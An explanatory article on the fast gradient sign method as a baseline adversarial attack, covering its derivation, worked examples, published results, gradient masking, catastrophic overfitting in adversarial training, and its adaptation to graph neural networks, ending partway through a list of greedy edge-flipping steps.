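# The fast gradient sign method as a baseline attack, and its limits on graph and sequence models

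## What is the fast gradient sign method, and what does it serve as a baseline for?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to make a trained neural network give a wrong answer by changing its input slightly. It moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, with each direction set by the gradient of the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in work on image classifiers, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method needs one gradient computation per input, so researchers usually run it first when they test how robust a model is. They also use it on data other than photographs. For example, *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification with 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* (2025) applies it to a classifier that detects denial-of-service attacks in network traffic.

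### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, small deliberate changes hurt accuracy more than much larger random noise. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

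To find such changes, Szegedy and his co-authors used the L-BFGS optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make the model output a label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search succeeded on every image they tried, but it required solving a new optimisation problem for each one, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. FGSM instead fixes the size of the change in advance and uses a single step to increase the model's error as much as possible.

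How much an attack proves depends on what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the security term "threat model" for a statement of these assumptions, and they argue that without one a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify. The vocabulary is short:

- An untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer, a targeted attack at one particular wrong answer.
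- A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs.
- A transfer attack is one that the attacker computes on a different model, the surrogate, and then uses against the real target.
- Evasion means changing inputs after training, and poisoning means changing the data on which the model trains.
- The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make.

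FGSM is a white-box evasion attack. Its budget, ε, limits the largest change to any single feature (the ℓ∞ or max norm), but not how many features change. With ε = 0.25, the attacker may change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.25.

The white-box setting gives the attacker the model's parameters, which few real attackers have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the usual reason in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is that this setting tests a system against the worst case. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

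### The formula and the procedure

FGSM computes the new input x′ from the old input x as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, y the correct label and J the loss. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature grows. The attacker follows five steps.

1. Run the model forward on x and compute the loss for the label y.
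2. Run backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, but carry it all the way back to the input and leave the parameters as they are.
3. Keep only the sign of each number in the gradient: +1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
5. Clip the result to the valid range, so that a pixel at 0.9 with a step of +0.25 ends at 1.0 and not at 1.15.

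The 2014 formula does not include the fifth step, clipping. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely known software implementation in which clipping is optional. Anyone comparing two published FGSM results should therefore check whether both used it.

Computing the single gradient accounts for nearly all of FGSM's computation, and some researchers now try to avoid it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) compares plain FGSM with a variant that skips the backward pass. The variant takes the activations of one hidden layer during the forward pass, estimates the gradient from them with a linear formula, and uses the sign of the estimate.

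The choice of y can distort the measured accuracy of a model trained and tested on FGSM examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM test images more accurately than clean ones. They attribute this effect, which they call label leaking, to the network having learned to recognize a simple, predictable trace of the true label that a single step computed from that label leaves in the image. They recommend computing the step from the label that the model itself predicts.

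For a targeted attack the sign in front of ε changes, and the wanted label takes the place of the true one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y_target))

In the targeted version, the step moves in the direction that lowers the loss for the target label, which raises the model's probability for that label. Kurakin and his co-authors often chose the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the image. This target is hard to reach, and choosing it doesn't require the true label.

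### An example by hand

A logistic model with three input features computes a score, the weighted sum of the features, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the weights are w = (0.5, −1.0, 0.2), with no constant term, and the input x = (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) has true label +1. The score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the model correctly predicts +1, with a probability of about 0.60.

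The loss for the label +1 is log(1 + e^(−score)). Its gradient with respect to the input is −0.40 times the weight vector, where 0.40 is the probability the model gives the wrong label. The attack with ε = 0.25 runs as follows.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | |
| Input x | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.08 | |
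| Sign of the gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| New input x′ | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.025 |

The new score is 0.375 − 0.45 + 0.05 = −0.025, so the label flips to −1. The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.25 × 1.7 = 0.425. Clipping to a valid range of 0 to 1 would change nothing here.

The attack's success depended on both the direction and the size of the change. Adding 0.25 to all three features, a change of the same size, would have lowered the score only to 0.325. With the attack's original direction but ε = 0.2, the score would fall only to 0.06 and the label would not change.

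It also helps to check which formula an author calls FGSM. The formula that Papernot and colleagues print leaves out the sign function, presumably by mistake, and adds ε times the gradient itself. On this example, that version lowers the same model's score only to about 0.27, and the attack fails.

A model with two classes has only one wrong answer, so the targeted formula gives the same x′ here as the untargeted one. With ten or a thousand classes, the two formulas usually give different x′.

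### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same computation on a logistic model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on attacked ones. On all ten MNIST digits, at the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier (the extension of logistic regression to several classes) misclassified 99.9% of the attacked test images, and a maxout network, a deeper model whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. The maxout network was far more confident in its wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier.

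On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The paper's best-known figure shows a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified differently after an imperceptible change with ε = 0.007.

These budgets are on different scales, so comparing them reveals little about which network was sturdier. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white. The paper justified this large value by arguing that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people could still read the attacked digits easily. The CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation. For GoogLeNet, 0.007 corresponded to the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

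Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories. It raised the error rate to between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A comparable network misclassified about 22% of images without an attack. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference. Roughly a third of the images were still classified correctly under FGSM, whereas an attack that repeated small targeted steps succeeded on more than 99%.

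### What a baseline attack can and cannot show

A robustness test aims to measure the worst case, which is the highest loss that any input within the attack budget can produce. For one input x, Carlini and colleagues write this as the maximum of the loss over all x′ whose distance from x is less than ε, and then average over the data. Computing that maximum exactly is usually infeasible. FGSM supplies one candidate x′, whose loss cannot exceed the maximum, so a model's accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker with the same budget.

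So a successful attack is much stronger evidence of vulnerability than a failed attack is of robustness. If the model gets x′ wrong, the tester has a counterexample that proves the model is vulnerable at that budget, provided that x′ could really occur as an input and its correct label is still y. These assumptions are mostly safe for images. If the model gets x′ right, the tester has checked only one of an enormous number of points and knows little about the rest.

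Kurakin and his co-authors trained an ImageNet classifier on examples from a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. Under that same attack, at a budget of 16 out of 255, the classifier kept 73.9% accuracy, close to its 77.6% on clean images, while an ordinary network fell to 29.5%. When the attack instead took many small steps within the same budget, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

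*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traces such results to the gradients. During training, the network had learned to degrade the information in its own gradient, so a single step no longer led to a harmful input, even though such inputs were as close as before. This is usually called gradient masking. The evidence came from transfer attacks, in which single-step examples computed on other models caused more errors than those computed on the network itself. If the network were robust, an attacker with less access to it should not do better.

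Goodfellow himself later wrote, with Carlini and other co-authors, that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack". It was meant to show how linearly neural networks behave. They accept it as one part of an evaluation, but not as the only part. NIST notes a long record of defences that did well against weak attacks but were broken by stronger ones soon after publication.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as one of the earliest gradient attacks and rates iterative attacks as more effective. One of these is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small signed steps and brings the result of each back inside the perturbation budget. *SDM* (2026) places FGSM first in a line of attacks that continues with PGD and then APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. *FastAT Benchmark*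 (2026) compares more than twenty fast methods for training robust models. It includes training on FGSM examples as a baseline, but its final test of every model uses PGD and other attacks.

FGSM is still useful for finding badly vulnerable models within seconds and as a baseline for stronger attacks. Carlini and his co-authors advise testers to verify that iterative attacks outperform single-step ones. If the single-step attack does better, that points to a mistake in the attack or to masked gradients. However, FGSM error rates alone cannot show which of two models is more robust. Suppose FGSM causes 90% errors on one network and 30% on another. The second network may be more robust, but its gradient may instead mislead the attack, or the same ε may be a smaller change on its input scale.

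### Inputs other than images

FGSM assumes that adding ±ε to a feature gives another valid input. This holds for numeric vectors whose entries can take any value in a range, and closely enough for images. NIST contrasts such inputs with text, which is discrete, and with network traffic and program files, which must follow format rules. Attacks designed for continuous data often produce infeasible inputs in these domains. The perturbation budget may also have to change. For binary features, Carlini et al. suggest limiting the number of features changed instead of the size of each change.

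A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. Cora, a standard test case, has 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges, and the task is to sort each document into one of seven subject classes. A model takes such a graph as input in the form of two tables. The node feature matrix X has one row per node, and in Cora each row has 1,433 entries that record the document's words. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Some graphs also have edge features, which are numbers attached to an edge, such as the duration and byte count of a network connection.

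A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node's vector in rounds, a process called message passing. In each round, a node merges its neighbours' vectors into one and computes its own new vector from the result. After one round, a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two rounds, it also reflects their neighbours.

The graph convolutional layer of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is among the simplest forms. Every node takes a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights that all nodes share, and applies a simple nonlinear function. For all nodes at once:

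H′ = σ(ÂHW)

H holds the current node vectors, one per row, and equals X in the first layer. W is the learned matrix, and σ is the nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that the node's own vector is included in the sum. Each nonzero entry is then scaled to 1/√(d·d′), where d and d′ are the numbers of edges at the two nodes, including self-edges. This keeps nodes with many neighbours from producing huge sums. For example, if two nodes share a single edge and have one feature each, 1.0 and 0.2, all four entries of Â are 1/2, and multiplying by Â gives both nodes the value 0.6. Without the edge, they would keep 1.0 and 0.2.

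Kipf and Welling stack two such layers to output class probabilities. Their formula is differentiable in X and A, so the backward pass of FGSM gives a gradient for both. Changing one document's features can also alter the prediction for another document up to two links away. Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate here because training uses the features and links of all documents, but the labels of only a few. Someone who edits a test document before training has therefore poisoned the data.

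Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional layer does not use edge features. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general form that includes them. For every edge, a learned function computes a message from the vectors of the two nodes and the features of the edge. Each node adds up the messages it receives, and a learned update function combines the sum with the node's old vector. If the task concerns the whole graph, a final function combines all the node vectors into one answer. In the paper's application, the nodes are atoms, the edge features are the bond type and the distance between the two atoms, and the answer is a property of the molecule. The graph convolutional layer is the special case in which the message is the neighbour's vector times a fixed number.

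A time series, such as an electrocardiogram or a record of hourly temperatures, is a sequence of numbers, so adding ±ε to each reading gives another sequence of numbers. Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A language model represents each token by a vector, its embedding, which it looks up in a learned table. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the embedding and add ε times its sign, but the resulting vector will almost never be the embedding of any token in the table.

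## When is one signed step close to the worst perturbation?

FGSM finds the worst perturbation when the model's score is a linear function of the input, as in logistic regression. For other models, how well it approximates the worst perturbation depends on how much the gradient changes within the budget ε. A single step raises the loss almost as much as many small steps do on some image classifiers, but on others it misses nearly every adversarial example or even lowers the loss.

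### The best step for a given budget

Goodfellow and colleagues obtained the formula by replacing the loss with a linear approximation around the input. Write η for the change to the input and g for the gradient of the loss at x. For small changes,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η, where g·η = g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants to maximize g·η while keeping each coordinate of η between −ε and ε. Each feature adds its own term, gᵢηᵢ, to the sum, and the limit on one feature doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative, and either one adds ε|gᵢ|. Together these choices give η = ε · sign(g), which is the FGSM perturbation, and they raise the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ.

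The sign function therefore comes from the max-norm budget. Under that budget, moving one feature leaves just as much room to move the next, so even a feature with a tiny gradient should move the full distance. A different budget leads to a different best step:

| Limit on the change | Best step for a fixed gradient g | Rise in the approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| No feature moves by more than ε | ε · sign(g) | ε × sum of the absolute gradients |
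| The Euclidean length of η is at most ε | g scaled to length ε | ε × Euclidean length of g |
| At most k features move, each by at most ε | ±ε on the k features with the largest absolute gradients, 0 elsewhere | ε × sum of the k largest absolute gradients |

In the three-feature logistic model from the previous section, with weights 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2, the worst perturbation depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. FGSM at ε = 0.25 lowered the score from 0.4 to −0.025 with a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.25 × √3, or about 0.43. An attacker limited only by that Euclidean length would change the features by about −0.19, +0.38 and −0.08, which lowers the score further, to −0.09. This step breaks the max-norm limit because the second feature moves by more than 0.25. An attacker who may change only one feature, by at most 0.25, would choose the second, and the score would fall only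 to 0.15, so the label would not change.

The last row of the table applies to graphs. An attacker can usually add or remove only a limited number of edges, and each entry of the adjacency matrix can only switch between 0 and 1. The best step then changes a few entries instead of making a small signed change to every entry. Many graph attacks flip the entry with the best gradient score, recompute the gradient and repeat.

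### Linear models and the number of features

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case at any ε. The loss is a curved function of the input, but it depends on the input only through a linear score, and it always rises as that score moves towards the wrong label. The signed step moves the score as far in that direction as ε allows, which maximises the loss.

In the worked example, the gradient predicts a rise in loss of 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17. The loss actually rises from 0.51 to 0.71, which is an increase of 0.19 when calculated from the unrounded values. The linear approximation therefore slightly underestimates the increase, but it still finds exactly the worst perturbation.

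The same reasoning applies more generally if, throughout the box of inputs within ε of x, increasing any given feature either never lowers the loss or never raises it. The attacker can then push each feature to whichever limit gives the higher loss, and the resulting corner has the highest loss in the box. The gradient may change in size across the box, as long as none of its signs change.

A softmax classifier with several classes can violate this condition even without hidden layers. Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes. The loss of such a classifier is convex in the input, so it never lies below its linear approximation. A signed step therefore can't lower the loss, but another corner of the box may raise it more.

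Linearity also explains how changes too small to notice can alter the answer. If a linear model has n features and its weights have a mean absolute value of m, FGSM changes the score by ε·m·n. For a model with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input and m = 0.05, a signed step with ε = 0.25 moves the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Random changes of ±0.25 per pixel mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, these changes typically move the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, so the signed step moves it 28 times as far.

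The effect grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same, but a model with more inputs may have smaller weights. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does under common random initialisation schemes, the effect grows in proportion to √n.

### When the step overshoots

The next term in the approximation measures curvature:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η + ½ ηᵀHη

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, so FGSM becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, add that among perturbations with the same max norm, those with a smaller Euclidean length have less linear approximation error. FGSM moves to a corner of the box, where the Euclidean length is ε√n, the largest the budget allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers,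 so at ε = 8/255 the length is about 1.7, although no value changes by more than about 0.03.

A loss with one input shows how the step can fail. Let J(x) = x − 5x², start at x = 0 and set ε = 0.5. The gradient at 0 is 1, so FGSM moves to x = 0.5. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.5 there, but the actual loss is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, which is lower than the starting value of 0. The step has the correct sign but overshoots x = 0.1, where the loss reaches 0.05, its maximum within the budget. For this function, FGSM lowers the loss at every ε above 0.2.

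In neural networks trained on single-step attacks, the loss on some training images also fell after the attack step that should have raised it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these images "abnormal adversarial examples".

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces the risk of overshooting by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. For the max-norm budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

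xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. The attack can start at the original input or at a random point in the box, and a tester can repeat it from several random points and keep the most harmful result. In the one-input example, steps of 0.05 lead from 0 to 0.05 and then to 0.1, where the gradient is zero and the loss peaks.

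PGD with 20 steps needs 20 gradient computations, while FGSM needs one. Even so, PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss may have several peaks. Mądry and his co-authors ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better points than PGD does, though they accept that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could exist.

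The same experiments give a reason to distrust a single step at large budgets. As the budget grew, the harmful perturbations aligned less and less with the gradient at the original image. Some even had a negative dot product with it, so the linear approximation predicted that they would lower the loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient changes inside the box using gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point within ε, averaged over many images. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in the box and is close to 0 if the gradients are nearly orthogonal. They tracked it while training a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the first 20 or so epochs (passes through the training data), the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so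 one signed step was almost as good as PGD. The alignment was 0.95 at the end of that period. FGSM did not stay this close to PGD, for reasons related to training that are discussed below.

### Zero gradients and gradient masking

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient of 0.000001 produces the same step as a gradient of 10, but a gradient of exactly zero produces no step. The gradient can reach zero when an extremely confident model's output saturates, meaning the probability is so close to 1 that it barely responds to the input.

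Multiplying the weights of the three-feature logistic model by 50 leaves its decision boundary and robustness unchanged, and raises the input's score from 0.4 to 20. The same x′ from FGSM at ε = 0.25 is still misclassified, with a score of −1.25. But the model now gives the correct label for the original input a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. Code that computes the gradient from one minus this probability gets zero for every feature, so FGSM returns the original input and the tester records a correct answer under attack.

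Some models have zero gradients almost everywhere by design. For example, if a preprocessing step turns every pixel fully black or fully white, a tiny change to a grey pixel almost never affects the output. A change of ε may still push many pixels across the threshold.

A zero gradient can also reflect real stability. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give the example of hidden units that output zero until their input exceeds 1. If the network's input vector is small enough, every unit outputs zero, and no small change to it will alter the network's output.

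Gradient masking means that adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient does not lead to them. The gradient may be zero or may point in a direction that raises the loss only over a very short distance, as in the overshoot example. PGD can handle the second problem if its steps are short enough. With a zero gradient, it fails just as FGSM does, unless it starts from a random point where the gradient is informative.

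### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) shows how misleading a weak attack can be. At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM examples from the current network and minimised the average of the loss on clean and attacked images. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise instead still misclassified most FGSM examples, 86.2% with random changes of ±ε and 90.4% with uniform noise between −ε and ε.

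The gain was large, but it was measured against the attack used in training. Examples computed on the original network caused 19.6% errors on the trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the trained network itself. The trained network's own gradient may therefore already have been a slightly poor guide to the worst perturbation.

The gap between one-step and iterative attacks was much bigger for the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples. Even at a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 73.5% under the one-step attack and 29.1% under the iterative one. An ordinary network had 23.3% accuracy under the same iterative attack, so training on one-step examples added about six percentage points. Against an iterative attack that aimed for any wrong class, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget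 they tested.

Part of the apparent robustness came from label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label. Kurakin and his co-authors count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. When they retested the 2014 MNIST network, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. This is under one percentage point, so leaking explains very little of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%. The effect was much stronger on ImageNet.

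They report that the effect vanishes if the attack doesn't use the true label or takes several steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the first claim, reporting higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use true labels. It proposes that one-step training bends the loss until the signed step lowers it, as in the overshoot example. If so, replacing the true label with the model's prediction removes one source of error but does not make FGSM a reliable test of a model trained on FGSM.

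The size of the perturbation budget used in training also matters. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking from one-step training on ImageNet with a budget of 16, and similar problems on smaller images with budgets of 12 or 16. Its method uses two steps of 8 instead to avoid these problems.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Later work showed that a model trained on one-step attacks can become truly robust and then suddenly lose that robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 with several versions of the training attack and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

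| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point in the box, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A random start made one-step training nearly as effective as PGD training, in less than a fifth of the time. To check that this robustness was real, Wong and his co-authors tested small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which certifies an image only if no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. Gradient masking can't affect the result. At ε = 0.1, the method certified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with randomly started FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.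 An attack too weak for testing robustness can therefore be good enough for training, at least on an easy task.

Wong and his co-authors suggested that random starts helped by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that every perturbation ended at a corner of the box, as FGSM perturbations do. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the lack of diversity did no harm. They argue instead that a random start followed by clipping shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. When they shortened the ordinary FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 and stopped training early, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start. The random start also stopped working at larger budgets, and accuracy under PGD was 0% at ε = 10/255.

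Around epoch 23, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 in the gradient-tracking experiment dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Anyone testing only with FGSM would have concluded that the network had become twice as robust.

They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small pixel changes. Setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters like this, but adding a penalty for low gradient alignment prevented the collapse. The penalty made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

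Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event more closely by saving a CIFAR-10 network's weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so an iterative attack with too few steps can miss the collapse.

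Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but accuracy under PGD dropped by 69–77% of its starting value. The small change in loss would explain why training doesn't correct the problem. For a modified training method, Pan prevented the collapse by resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD dropped. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted too.

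Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a few abnormal adversarial examples appear beforehand, and proposes a penalty to suppress them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a fixed response. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts may be compatible, since a change in the weights could produce all three effects.

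### The dispute over linearity

The success of such a simple attack led Goodfellow and colleagues to argue that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear. Others had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Designers choose components such as rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, partly because networks that behave linearly are easier to train. In such networks, many small changes to the input can add up, as they do in a linear model.

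"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives two further pieces of evidence for its linear explanation. As ε varied along the FGSM direction for an MNIST digit, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers covered a wide range of ε instead of isolated points. The explanation also fits the fact that adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks learn something close to the same linear classifier, the same perturbation should fool them in the same way. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the linear explanation does not account for every shared mistake.

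*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. The paper's algorithm finds every region that a straight line between two inputs crosses. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear around the image. It also tended to cross more regions than a line in a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36 for normally trained networks in one set of tests. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

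These results rule out the strict claim that an image and its adversarial version lie in one linear region. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the gradient is a useful guide. Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the argument doesn't need strict linearity, and they use the 250% figure to argue against the weaker version. But such a difference can come from a change in the gradient's length as well as its direction. If the gradient grows to 3.5 times its original length but keeps the same direction, it differs from the original by 250%, and the signed step is still the best one. The lines they examined also led to inputs that the network misclassified, so the attack succeeded despite the linear regions in between.

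They also found that networks trained to resist attacks, with PGD or with a method that computes provable bounds, had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. This complicates the claim that vulnerable networks are "too linear". Robustness depends on the slope as well as the curvature. A linear model with large weights is easy to attack, but a network that is nearly flat around each image is both linear and robust.

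Mathematical work supports a weaker form of the linear explanation. Montanari and Wu studied fully connected networks with random weights, as they are before training. They proved that as the number of inputs and the width of the network grow, one step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with probability approaching 1, even though the step becomes vanishingly small relative to the input. Their proof removes the limits on network width that earlier proofs required. It requires the network to be approximately linear along the gradient, but not in every direction around the input. Their step is the scaled gradient for a Euclidean budget, not the signed step of FGSM.

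The theorem matches what Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured at the start of training, when a ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85. It does not cover trained networks. Montanari and Wu cite a result for trained two-layer networks, but it applies only when the number of training examples is at most about the square root of the input dimension. For MNIST's 784-pixel images, that limit is about 28 examples, and the training set has 60,000. Training can also remove the linearity that random weights provide. After catastrophic overfitting, the same ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.04.

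## Does the method work when edges and node features can only be switched on or off?

FGSM cannot run unchanged on a graph whose entries are all 0 or 1, because adding ε produces values other than 0 and 1. Researchers instead use the gradient to choose a few entries to flip. Many graph papers still call this method FGSM, although it is a greedy attack that typically recomputes the gradient after every flip. The attack sometimes picks the wrong entry because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a flip is a large change. In published tests, these mistakes barely weakened the attack on some graphs but weakened it greatly on others.

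### A binary entry has no small step

With ε = 0.25, FGSM would change the value for a missing link in the Cora citation graph from 0 to 0.25. A graph neural network can compute with that value, but no set of documents could produce it, because a document either cites another or doesn't. The same problem arises with node features that record whether a word occurs in a document.

Rounding the result back to 0 or 1 does not help. If ε is below 0.5, every entry returns to its old value, so the attack has no effect. If ε is above 0.5, the attack flips every entry whose gradient points towards the other value. A document in Cora has about four links on average, out of a possible 2,707. If half of the gradients for its missing links were positive, FGSM would add about 1,350 links.

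Attackers on graphs therefore limit how many entries they flip and, as in the last row of the budget table above, choose those with the largest useful gradients. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that a limit on flips alone may not keep an attack unnoticeable. They also require the distribution of links per node to stay roughly the same, and they let the attacker add a word to a document only if it often occurs alongside the words already there. Without the rule on words, their attack added "david" to papers on neural networks.

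### The greedy gradient attack

Suppose an attacker wants a network to misclassify one node, the target, by changing edges. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Treat every entry of the adjacency matrix as a real number and compute the gradient of the target's loss for each one, including the zeros.
2. If the graph is undirected, add up the gradients of the two entries that represent the same edge.
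3. Discard the flips that would not help. An entry at 1 can only fall, so it needs a negative gradient. An entry at 0 can only rise, so it needs a positive one.
4. Flip the remaining entry with the largest absolute gradient.
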